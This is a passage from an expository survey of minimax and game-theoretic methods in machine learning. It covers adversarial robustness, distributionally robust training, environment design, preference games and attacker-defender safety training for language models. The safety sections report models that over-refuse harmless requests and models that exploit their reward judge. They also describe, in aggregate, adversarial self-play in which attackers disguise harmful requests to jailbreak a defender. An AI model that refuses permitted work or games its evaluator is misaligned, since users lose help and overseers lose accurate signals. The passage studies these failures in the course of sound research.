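Researchers dispute whether this loss is unavoidable. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that it can be inherent in the data. In an example like theirs, one strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. A hundred weak features each average 0.2 times the label, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The average of the weak features has the right sign 97.7% of the time, so a classifier that uses it is more accurate than one that relies on the strong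 feature. But an attacker with ε = 0.4 can shift every weak feature by 0.4, so that they look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The accuracy of the classifier that uses the average then falls to 2.3%, while the strong feature still gives 90%.

No classifier can avoid the conflict in this example. Only the strong feature distinguishes an attacked input from an unaltered input with the opposite label. Each value of that feature is at most nine times as likely for one kind of input as for the other, so accuracy under attack is at most nine times the ordinary error rate. A classifier with 97.7% ordinary accuracy therefore gets at most 21% under attack.

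This proves that the trade-off is unavoidable for some data, but it doesn't prove this for photographs. Tianyu Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could reconcile the two goals, since the usual one requires the same prediction for every allowed change. The 727 altered images that no longer fit their labels support that objection. The loss of ordinary accuracy has also shrunk. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 had an average ordinary accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 77.4% for those from 2024. But Bunzel found only two small cases in which a robust model beat its matched ordinary one, so for now a developer should expect to lose some ordinary accuracy.

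### The case against the zero-sum form

Robey and colleagues trace several of these failures to the objective. The developer wants to reduce the number of errors, but that number jumps as the weights change and has no useful gradient. Adversarial training therefore uses a smooth *surrogate*, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. A suitably scaled surrogate is an upper bound on the error, counted as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The developer can therefore limit errors by minimizing the surrogate, but the attacker can raise it without causing an error.

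An attacker who maximizes the cross-entropy loss can fail to cause a misclassification. With ten classes, a network that assigns a probability of 11% to the correct class and about 9.9% to each of the others classifies the input correctly, with a loss of 2.21. If it instead assigns 49% to the correct class and 51% to a single wrong class, it misclassifies the input with a loss of only 0.71, so the attacker would choose the first outcome.

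Robey and colleagues also built a classifier in which this happens. It has two inputs and gives three classes the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the point (0, −1) the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the first class is correct. The attacker may move the point by a distance of up to 0.8:

| Attacker's move | Scores | Cross-entropy loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Right |
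| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Wrong |

The first move has the highest loss of any allowed move but causes no error. With only two classes, the highest-loss move would cause an error if any allowed move did, because the loss then rises exactly when the gap between the two scores moves in the attacker's favour.

Their remedy gives the players different objectives. The attacker maximizes the *negative margin*, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, which is positive when the attack succeeds. The developer minimizes the cross-entropy loss at the input the attacker finds. In the example, both players now prefer the second move, where the developer's loss is lower. The new game is therefore not zero-sum, however the payoffs are rescaled, although the conflict over actual errors still is.

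The resulting attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the most successful. Robey and colleagues used it to train a small network on CIFAR-10. The table compares accuracy at the best stopping point with accuracy at the end of training:

| Training attack | Under 10-step PGD, best and final | Under APGD, best and final | Unaltered images, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.7%, 39.9% | 44.4%, 42.6% | 83.2% |
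| BETA, 10 steps | 45.7%, 45.4% | 44.3%, 44.1% | 85.3% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 50.0%, 48.7% | 45.3%, 45.3% | 81.7% |

BETA nearly eliminated robust overfitting, but at the best stopping point it performed about as well as PGD with the same number of steps. Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong surrogate causes the overfitting. Results from one network on one dataset are weak evidence for that, especially because BETA also searches nine times per image. On ImageNet, BETA would need 999 searches per image, so early stopping is a remedy that takes less compute.

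The argument is more useful in practice for testing than for training. On nine leading models, BETA's estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, and BETA ran about five times as fast. One of AutoAttack's components, which also targets each wrong class separately, did equally well alone. A developer who tests only with cross-entropy attacks should therefore add one that targets wrong classes directly.

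### When a randomized classifier helps

Suppose a developer has two classifiers. One small change to an image fools the first, another fools the second, and no allowed change fools both. An attacker who knows which classifier is in use always succeeds. If the developer picks the classifier by coin toss after the attacker has chosen a change, the attacker succeeds only half the time. The attacker has to randomize too, because a developer who could predict the change would use the classifier it doesn't fool.

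*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proved, for its version of the game, that no equilibrium exists in pure strategies and that some mixture of classifiers beats any single one in the worst case, provided the attacker does not randomize. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) let both sides randomize and proved that max-min and min-max are then equal, so approximate equilibria always exist. It also gave the first algorithms for training a mixture that comes close to the game's value. General methods for continuous games are hard to apply here. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) points out that several assume unrestricted moves, while the attacker must stay within ε of the image.

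The benefit of choosing randomly between classifiers depends on how often one change to an input fools several of them. On CIFAR-10, a seven-step PGD attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 50.0%, while the same attack computed on an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%. Choosing between the two networks by coin toss would give about 57% accuracy against an attacker who targets only one of them. An attacker who targets their average would do better, so the real gain would be smaller.

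Randomizing among classifiers also fails if the attacker can see which one was drawn or can try again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, an attacker who tries five times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that lets users resubmit the same image should therefore use the same classifier every time it receives that image, or limit the number of attempts. But reusing the classifier lets an attacker work out from its answers which one it is.

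## Guarding against the worst data distribution or environment

Even without an attacker, a model can fail because the data it receives in use differ from its training data. Minimax methods can help here too. The opponent now chooses the whole data distribution, or the environment in which an agent acts, rather than altering one input at a time.

### A game against nature

Abraham Wald framed statistics as a game of this kind in the 1940s. A statistician chooses a rule that turns any dataset into a decision, an imaginary player called nature chooses the true state of the world, and the statistician incurs the expected loss. Wald (1949) proved theorems about zero-sum games in *Statistical Decision Functions* and used them to show that a minimax rule exists under weak conditions.

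Suppose the statistician must estimate a coin's probability of heads, p, from 100 tosses, with the squared error as the loss. The usual estimate is the number of heads, X, divided by 100. Its expected squared error is p(1 − p)/100, which peaks at 0.0025 when p = 1/2. The minimax estimate is (X + 5)/110, and its expected squared error is 0.0021 for every p. This estimate is also the best response if nature draws p from a certain bell-shaped distribution centred on 1/2, so the two strategies form a saddle point.

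Despite its guarantee, the minimax estimate has a lower expected squared error than the usual estimate only when p is between about 0.29 and 0.71. At p = 0.1, the usual estimate's expected squared error is 0.0009, less than half that of the minimax estimate.

A minimax rule plans for the worst state even when no opponent chooses the state, as with a coin's unknown probability of heads. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) objects that this treats every situation with extreme pessimism. The usual defence is that the statistician may have no sound basis for assigning probabilities to the states, and a minimax rule gives a guarantee without them. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, recommends first discarding any option if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. There is no clearly best way to choose among the rest, so minimax is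 one reasonable criterion among several.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also note that many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix. That many people share this preference doesn't make it wise. The saddle point offers a more useful test. The minimax estimate is the one a statistician would use if they believed in nature's bell-shaped distribution, so we can ask whether that belief is reasonable. For the rate of a rare disease, it would be absurd, and the minimax estimate would be a poor choice.

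### What nature may choose

*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) trains a model θ against the worst distribution P in a chosen set:

minimize over θ [ max over P in the set of the average loss of θ under P ]

The main decision is which distributions to include in this *ambiguity set*. DRO is ordinary training if the set contains only the training distribution, and only the single worst input matters if it contains every distribution. Early work, starting with Herbert Scarf in 1958, used all distributions with a given mean and variance. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so such sets always include implausible ones. Later work used all distributions within some distance of the observed data, and the developer can reduce that distance as more data arrive.

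A third option is to divide the data into groups and let nature choose only their proportions. Suppose one group makes up 90% of the data and the other 10%. Model A has an error rate of 5% on the large group and 40% on the small one, while model B has 10% and 15%.

| Share of the small group | Model A's error | Model B's error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| 15% | 10.25% | 10.75% |
| 20% | 12% | 11% |
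| 100% | 40% | 15% |

Model A has the lower average loss, but model B has the lower worst-group loss. Their average losses are equal when the small group makes up one sixth of the data. A developer who is sure that the share will stay below one sixth should choose A, even when planning for the worst case. If nature can choose any proportions, its best response is to put all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the developer should choose B.

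### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm for the group version. It starts with equal weights on the groups and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, each with the same probability, and draw a training example from it.
2. Raise the group's weight by the multiplicative weights rule, with the loss as nature's payoff.
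3. Take a gradient step on that example, scaled by the group's weight.

If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the average of the models approaches the minimax solution at a rate of 1/√T. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier method, which put all the weight on the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings.

They tested the algorithm on three tasks where a misleading cue usually gives the right answer. In one, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land. Another is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. The third is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test examples. Strong regularization means a large penalty on the weights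 for the two image tasks and early stopping for the text task.

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Ordinary, strongly regularized | Group DRO, strongly regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Sentences | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Without strong regularization, a large network can fit the training data so closely that the loss is near zero in every group. Group weights then make little difference, even though the network still fails on new examples from the rare group. Regularization prevents such a close fit, so lowering one group's loss means raising another's. Group DRO then protects the rare group, which ordinary training would sacrifice. Regularized group DRO lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points compared with ordinary training at standard settings.

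Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test loss. To make up for this, one can add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant tuned on validation data. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the group of 56 waterbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds dataset from 84.6% to 90.5%.

A simpler approach is to sample every group equally often and train as usual. With both methods carefully tuned, this gave 88.0% on waterbirds and 83.3% on hair colour, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On the sentence task it gave only 64.8%, below ordinary training. When losses are convex, the minimax theorem guarantees that some fixed weighting does as well as DRO, but neural networks lack that guarantee. In a counterexample with two data points, the robust model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives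 a model with a worst-case loss of 1.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example and protects only against changes in the proportions of those groups. It is a good choice when the developer already knows which misleading cue to worry about.

### Groups that are only noisy

The worst group may have a high loss because no model could do better on it. Suppose model B's error rates were 15% on the large group and 38% on the small one, instead of 10% and 15%. Minimizing the worst-group loss would still select B, even though this adds ten points of error on the large group and removes only two on the small one. If half of the small group's labels are random, a larger reduction may be impossible.

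*Minimax regret* corrects for this by subtracting the best achievable loss on each distribution from each model's loss. (This regret compares models on one distribution, unlike the regret over rounds of repeated play.) Model A's regrets are then 0 and 2 points and model B's are 10 and 0, so A is preferred because its maximum regret is smaller. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) traces the criterion to Leonard Savage's 1951 review of a book by Wald. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the two criteria agree only in special cases. One is when the best achievable loss is the same on every distribution.

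*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two sources of data. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to estimate the mean under squared error, and the only estimates allowed are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Estimate | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the random source | Largest regret |
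|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The true means are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is the better estimate overall. Minimizing the maximum loss gives 0.6 instead, because most of the loss on the random source is noise that no estimate can remove.

Regret can also choose badly. In another of their examples, slightly simplified here, there are three models:

| Model | Loss on the first distribution | Loss on the second | Largest regret |
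|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret picks model 2, although model 3 is almost as good on the first distribution and far better on the second. This happens because regret on the first distribution is measured against model 1's loss of 0. Without model 1, the largest regrets of models 2 and 3 would be 0.5 and 0.01, and minimax regret would pick model 3. A developer should therefore check which model has the lowest loss on each distribution, since overfitting may explain that low loss.

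### Environments that nobody can solve

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error in environments that the developer has to choose. If the environments are mazes, generating them at random rarely produces the long winding corridors that make a maze hard. A second network could instead be trained to build mazes in which the agent scores badly, but the easiest way to do that is to wall off the goal. Every agent then scores 0 and learns nothing. A single unsolvable maze in the set gives every policy the same worst-case score, so minimax loss can't be used to choose between policies.

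*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) solved this by adding a third network. Its method, PAIRED, trains an adversary that builds mazes and two agents that attempt them: the protagonist, which is the agent the developer wants, and the antagonist. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which is an estimate of the protagonist's regret. An unsolvable maze gives a reward of 0 − 0 = 0. If the antagonist scores 0.8 and the protagonist 0.2, the reward is 0.6. If faster solutions score higher, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

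Dennis and colleagues proved that minimax regret picks a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and the gap between success and failure scores is larger than the variation within either. Suppose success scores between 0.8 and 1 and failure between 0 and 0.1. A policy that solves every solvable maze has a regret of at most 0.2. A policy that fails even one solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.7 there, so minimax regret never picks it.

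They also proved that the protagonist plays a minimax-regret policy at equilibrium if the adversary and antagonist together play a best response to it. Training the three networks with gradients does not guarantee that they reach such an equilibrium. The regret estimate also has a weakness, because it gives the adversary no reward for a solvable maze that the antagonist cannot yet solve, just as it gives none for an impossible maze.

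In tests on two difficult human-designed mazes, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against a score-minimizing adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes never succeeded. Each figure comes from only five training runs with ten trials each, but the ranking fits the theory.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

A capable agent may still pursue the wrong goal. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to go to the corner, and then run there skilfully when the cheese is elsewhere. This is called *goal misgeneralization*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies whether minimax regret prevents it.

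Their first theorem shows why ordinary training can fail. Let scores run from 0 to 1, let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals, and suppose training gets within ε of the best average score. If α is at most ε, the corner-seeking policy can meet this requirement, because it loses at most 1 point on a fraction α of the levels, so its average loss is at most α. With α = ε = 0.01, it loses at most 0.01 on average in training. If every level in deployment separates the goals by more than 0.5, it loses more than 0.5 on average there.

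Under the second theorem, a policy within ε of the minimax regret scores within ε of the best possible average on any distribution of levels from the same space. This is because, if the agent sees the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level and has zero regret. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on every level, including those that are very rare in training. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound is looser.

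Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simulated mazes, with α from 0.001% to 10%. Training on random levels produced the right goal only when α reached about 10% in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third. The regret-based methods store high-regret levels and replay them, and the more advanced one also edits them. In the maze with the mouse and the corner, all of these methods produced the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower values. The editing method produced the right goal at every α above zero in all three mazes when a program calculated the best possible score for each level.

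That calculation is rarely available in practice, so the usual substitute is the highest score the agent has ever reached on the level. In the most complex maze, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the agent seldom reached a high score by luck on the levels that mattered. The substitute therefore underestimated regret on those levels, and the editing method did worse than random training. When α was zero, the editing method could succeed only if its edits could create levels that separate the goals.

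The theory also assumes that the reward is correct even in rare situations. If the designers forgot to reward the mouse for cheese outside the corner, going to the corner would have no regret, and the adversary would find no environment that exposes the wrong goal. These results make minimax regret a promising method for simulated environments with a reliable reward, but they don't show that it fixes wrong goals in general.

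### Weighting the data for language models

Language models train on text from many sources. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used group DRO to choose how much of each source to include. The researchers trained a small reference model in the usual way. They then trained a second small model while an adversary raised the weight of the sources where the second model's loss most exceeded the reference model's. They averaged the adversary's weights over the run and used the averages to set the mix of training data for a model about 30 times larger.

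The excess loss over the reference model serves as a proxy for regret. Subtracting the reference loss keeps the adversary from favoring text that is hard for any model to predict. Using the raw loss instead gave smaller gains. Excess loss has the same weakness as PAIRED's antagonist, because a source that the reference model failed to learn will appear to have little room for improvement.

On a collection of 22 sources, the method raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61%. The large model gained 6.5 percentage points in average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks, and it matched the original mixture's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. It also predicted text from all 22 sources better, including those whose share had fallen. However, the weights depended on the size of the small models. With 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million,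 most of the increase went to a different web source, and the gains were smaller.

More recent work has looked for methods that need less computation or apply more broadly. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) points out that large models usually see each text only once, so the weights may not settle until training has used up much of the data. *TANDEM* (2026) found that its method for setting the mixture did about as well as earlier methods when data were plentiful and better when they were scarce. *GRAPE* (2025) weights the target tasks as well as the sources, to perform well on all the tasks at once.

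The same idea now appears in later stages of training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts into bins by difficulty and gives more weight to bins with a high recent loss. It uses the average loss in each bin because the total would favour bins with more prompts. Since the weights depend on loss rather than regret, a bin full of prompts with wrong answer keys could also gain weight. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) shifts weight toward the hardest parts of each response. This raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems and by 2.7 on a coding test.

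*TPO* (2026), a method for training on human preferences, uses the group weights of Sagawa and colleagues but limits how far they can move from a reference mixture, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. In the earlier example with groups of 90% and 10%, a limit of 0.05 would let the adversary raise the small group's share to 15%, and model A would still win. A limit of 0.1 would allow 20%, and model B would win.

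## Training language models through two-player games

A language model can also train against another language model or a copy of itself. Researchers have used such games to train models on human preferences, make them safer and improve their reasoning.

### Preferences that no score can represent

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns scores that predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. The usual reward model assumes that people prefer an answer with score r over one with score s with probability 1/(1 + e^(s − r)).

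Suppose people prefer answer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. If A scores above B and B above C, A must also score above C, so no scores can reproduce this cycle. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives A 0.42, C 0 and B −0.42. These scores predict that people prefer A to C 60% of the time, but they actually prefer C to A 60% of the time. A model trained to maximize the scores would always answer A. The scores also depend on which pairs people happened to compare, as Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. If nobody had compared A with B, B would get the top score, even though people prefer A to B 90% of the time.

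Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the scores with a game. Each player chooses an answer or a mixture of answers, and the payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to the opponent's. The two players' payoffs always add up to 1, so the minimax theorem guarantees a solution. Both players have the same options, so the value is 1/2. In the example, the equilibrium plays A and B with probability 1/6 each and C with probability 2/3:

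| Win rate of | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

In a three-answer cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to how far the contest between the other two is from even. The contest between A and B is 40 points from even and the other two contests are 10 points from even, so C gets four times as much probability as each of the others.

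Cycles can arise even if every person is consistent. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, each answer beats the next by two to one. A small change in these shares moves the equilibrium slightly, but it can switch the top score from one answer to another. Munos and colleagues therefore consider the mixture a better reflection of a divided population. (Consistent people alone could not produce the 90%, 60% and 60% above. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three links in the cycle, so the percentages could add up to at most 200, not 210.)

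### Staying close to a reference model

A preference model is most reliable on answers like those it has seen, so Munos and colleagues penalize both players for moving away from a reference model μ. The first player maximizes, and the second minimizes,

P(π beats π′) − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π′, μ)

where π and π′ are the players' mixtures and τ is the strength of the penalty. This game has exactly one equilibrium, which the penalty shifts as in regularized self-play. If the reference model gives each of the three answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the new equilibrium plays A, B and C with probabilities of about 39%, 13% and 48%. Always answering C beats this mixture 52.6% of the time. With τ at 0.01, the probabilities are 19%, 15% and 66%, much closer to the original solution.

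Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. Blend the current model with the reference model.
2. Estimate how often each answer would beat the blend.
3. Starting from the blend, raise the probability of the better answers by multiplicative weights.

The last iterate converges to the penalized equilibrium, and after T steps its KL distance from that equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound guarantees a distance of 0.01 after about 80,000 steps when τ is 0.1 and 8 million when τ is 0.01, so reducing the bias by lowering τ requires many more steps for the same guarantee. The proof covers a table of probabilities, not a neural network.

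Munos and colleagues also trained networks to summarize text. A separate judge model preferred the best version of Nash-MD to an RLHF baseline in about 60% of comparisons. A model trained only to beat the fixed reference beat it in 94% of comparisons but beat the RLHF baseline in only 15%, so winning against the training opponent was a poor guide to quality. Munos and colleagues caution that the baseline used a different learned model of preferences, so the comparison does not show that the game is better than RLHF.

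### Reaching the original equilibrium

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. They proved that optimistic multiplicative weights still converges geometrically when the original game has several equilibria, as long as at least one of them gives every possible answer a positive probability. The three-answer example meets this condition, but a real language model can produce many garbled answers that no equilibrium would include. The guaranteed speed depends on the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability, so making that probability ten times smaller makes the guaranteed convergence a thousand times slower.

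Another approach leaves the language model unchanged and solves a small game for each prompt. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, sample N answers, have a preference model compare every pair, and find the equilibrium by linear programming. They prove that the duality gap is at most three times the preference model's error divided by the probability of the rarest possible answer. If that probability is 1% and the error is 0.001, the bound is 0.3, so some other answer might still beat the method's output 65% of the time. This guarantee requires about 3,000 sampled answers and 4.6 million comparisons. In practice the method did much better than the bound suggests, and on one summarization dataset it matched fine-tuned models. But they also prove that no algorithm can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor, so more computation can't make up for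 a poor preference model.

### Objections to the equilibrium mixture

An equilibrium mixture may give the same user different answers to the same question. Pásztor and colleagues object to this randomness and propose a *Stackelberg* game, in which a leader answers first and a follower sees that answer and tries to beat it. Without a penalty, this game always has a solution in which neither player randomizes. In the example, the leader can choose A or C, each of which wins 40% of the time against the follower's best reply. The leader wins less than half the time because the follower sees the actual answer, not only the probabilities.

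The follower is useful because it can improve a draft. In experiments, it beat both the RLHF and the equilibrium-based models, and it also improved answers from models it had not trained with. The leader alone did about as well as the equilibrium-based model. Part of the follower's advantage comes from seeing a draft, which requires generating an extra answer for each prompt.

The average win rate can also hide harm. An answer that is acceptable to everyone and one that pleases half the users but seriously harms the rest may both win half their comparisons. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues give bad outcomes extra weight in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026). The game is then generally no longer zero-sum, because both players can value a gamble below its average. They prove that it still has a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, so one model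 can find it by playing itself. In their tests, safety improved without a significant fall in the average win rate.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that training against a single opponent causes oscillation and narrow exploration. They instead train the model against several of its earlier versions, but their guarantee covers only the average policy, and only when all players share the same judge.

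None of these changes protects against a biased judge. If the preference model overrates long answers, the game's equilibrium will favour them. A developer can detect this by comparing the model's win rate under the training judge with its win rate under human raters or an unrelated judge. If it rises only under the training judge, the model is exploiting that judge. The developer can detect collapse onto one answer by sampling repeatedly from prompts with known preference cycles, then training a new opponent against the model.

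### Attackers and defenders

Safety training often alternates between finding prompts that make a model misbehave and training the model to resist them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead trained an attacker and a defender together. In their theoretical game, the attacker sends a prompt, the defender responds, and a reward model gives the exchange a score from −1 to 1. The defender's objective is to maximize this score, and the attacker's is to minimize it. They prove that at equilibrium the defender's response to every prompt scores at least 0, which they define as safe.

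The proof assumes that a refusal always scores exactly 0. The defender can then secure 0 by refusing everything, so the value of the game is at least 0. If some prompt led to a negative expected score, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the payoff below the value, which is impossible at equilibrium. For prompts the attacker doesn't send at equilibrium, this argument shows only that the average score is at least 0, so a defender that randomizes could still give an occasional harmful response. The proof also defines safety only by the reward model's score.

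The theorem does not rule out a useless model either. If even one prompt has no response that scores above 0, the value of the game is 0 and refusing every prompt is an optimal strategy.

To discourage needless refusals, Self-RedTeam starts half the rounds from harmless requests. The attacker disguises harmful requests as innocent ones and makes harmless requests look suspicious. The defender loses points for refusing a harmless request. One model plays both roles, with each role's reasoning hidden from the other. The training game is not exactly zero-sum because it includes extra rewards for correct formatting and for preserving the meaning of the original request.

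For a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of prepared attacks that succeeded on one test fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training only the defender on fixed attacks, with the same additional training on ordinary conversations, reduced it to 50.5%. An attack that adapts over several turns still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%, so the model was far from the safety the theorem describes.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also show what failure looks like:

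- **Narrow attacks.** An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With joint training, no tactic exceeded 30%.
- **Refusal as a safe move.** Latent adversarial training, a rival method, made a Llama model almost completely resistant to harmful requests, but its compliance with harmless ones fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.
- **Exploiting the judge.** They trained a version with a different judge and scored it with the original one. Most safety measures still improved, which suggests that the gains did not come from fooling one particular judge.

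### Making the safety game non-zero-sum

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the zero-sum form gives the attacker too easy a goal. If it makes the defender produce gibberish, the attacker wins, because gibberish is neither a helpful response nor a good way to decline. Their method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker only if the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. With simplified payoffs, a harmful request could end in these ways:

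| Defender's response | Defender's payoff | Zero-sum attacker's payoff | AdvGame attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful help | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In AdvGame, both players prefer a coin toss between the first two outcomes to gibberish, so the game is not strictly competitive. This shared preference keeps the attacker looking for prompts that mislead the defender rather than prompts that just make it produce gibberish.

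AdvGame also uses separate models for the two roles, since a model that can write harmful attacks may be unsafe as a defender. Its judge compares two responses instead of scoring each one, and running averages of the models' weights generate the training examples. The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Measure | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared attacks that succeed, HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
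| Prepared attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| Adaptive attacks in readable text that succeed | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Adaptive attacks in unreadable text that succeed | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests, WildJailbreak | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

On a Llama model, compliance with harmless requests fell further, from 98.8% to 69.9%, so AdvGame did not eliminate excessive refusal.

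The change of payoffs accounts for only part of these gains. A variant of AdvGame that scores responses individually, which makes it closer to Self-RedTeam, allowed 22.3% of WildJailbreak attacks and 14.9% of HarmBench attacks. That variant still differs from Self-RedTeam in its payoffs and its use of separate models. Removing other parts of the full method raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 8.5% to 16.6% with an untrained attacker, to 30.8% with individual scores, and to 49.5% without averaged weights. Comparing responses and averaging weights therefore mattered more than training the attacker. With individual scores, the training curves looked better while the safety results got worse, which Paulus and colleagues interpret as the models exploiting the judge.

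### Learning to reason from games

Self-play can also supply training data without human-written problems. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Each model played both sides and learned only from who won. They then tested the models on eight sets of problems, mostly in mathematics and science.

| Model | Average before | Average after |
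|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% |

Training the smallest model to copy 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its average only to 39.7%. Training against random opponents failed, and training against a fixed language model helped at first and then levelled off. These results are evidence that a changing opponent has a benefit beyond practice with the rules.

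It is less clear that the models learned to reason from the games. The two large gains were in base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, while those that had gained at most two points. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4%, almost as high as training on all three games did. A three-card game is unlikely to teach much mathematics, so part of the gain may come from drawing out abilities the model already had.

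Liu, Yu and colleagues looked for transfer from games to mathematics by having another language model classify the written reasoning. Case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of late game transcripts and 71% of mathematics solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the transcripts but only 28% of the solutions. These frequencies are consistent with transfer, but they don't show that the games caused the improvement in mathematics. Results on other games are also mixed. The model trained on all three games won 59.5% of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged over the three training games and three new ones, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6%.

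The training can fail through *thinking collapse*, in which the model stops writing out its reasoning and returns only a move. To prevent this, the training algorithm subtracts from each reward the average for that role in that game, so that a model does not get credit just for playing the easier side. Without this correction, the reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and the average score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

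The win rate in self-play can't reveal this failure. It stayed between 50% and 53% against a copy of the model from 16 steps earlier, which would also happen if the model had stopped improving. A developer therefore has to track the length of the reasoning and regularly test the model on problems outside the games.

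## Setting two AI debaters before a judge

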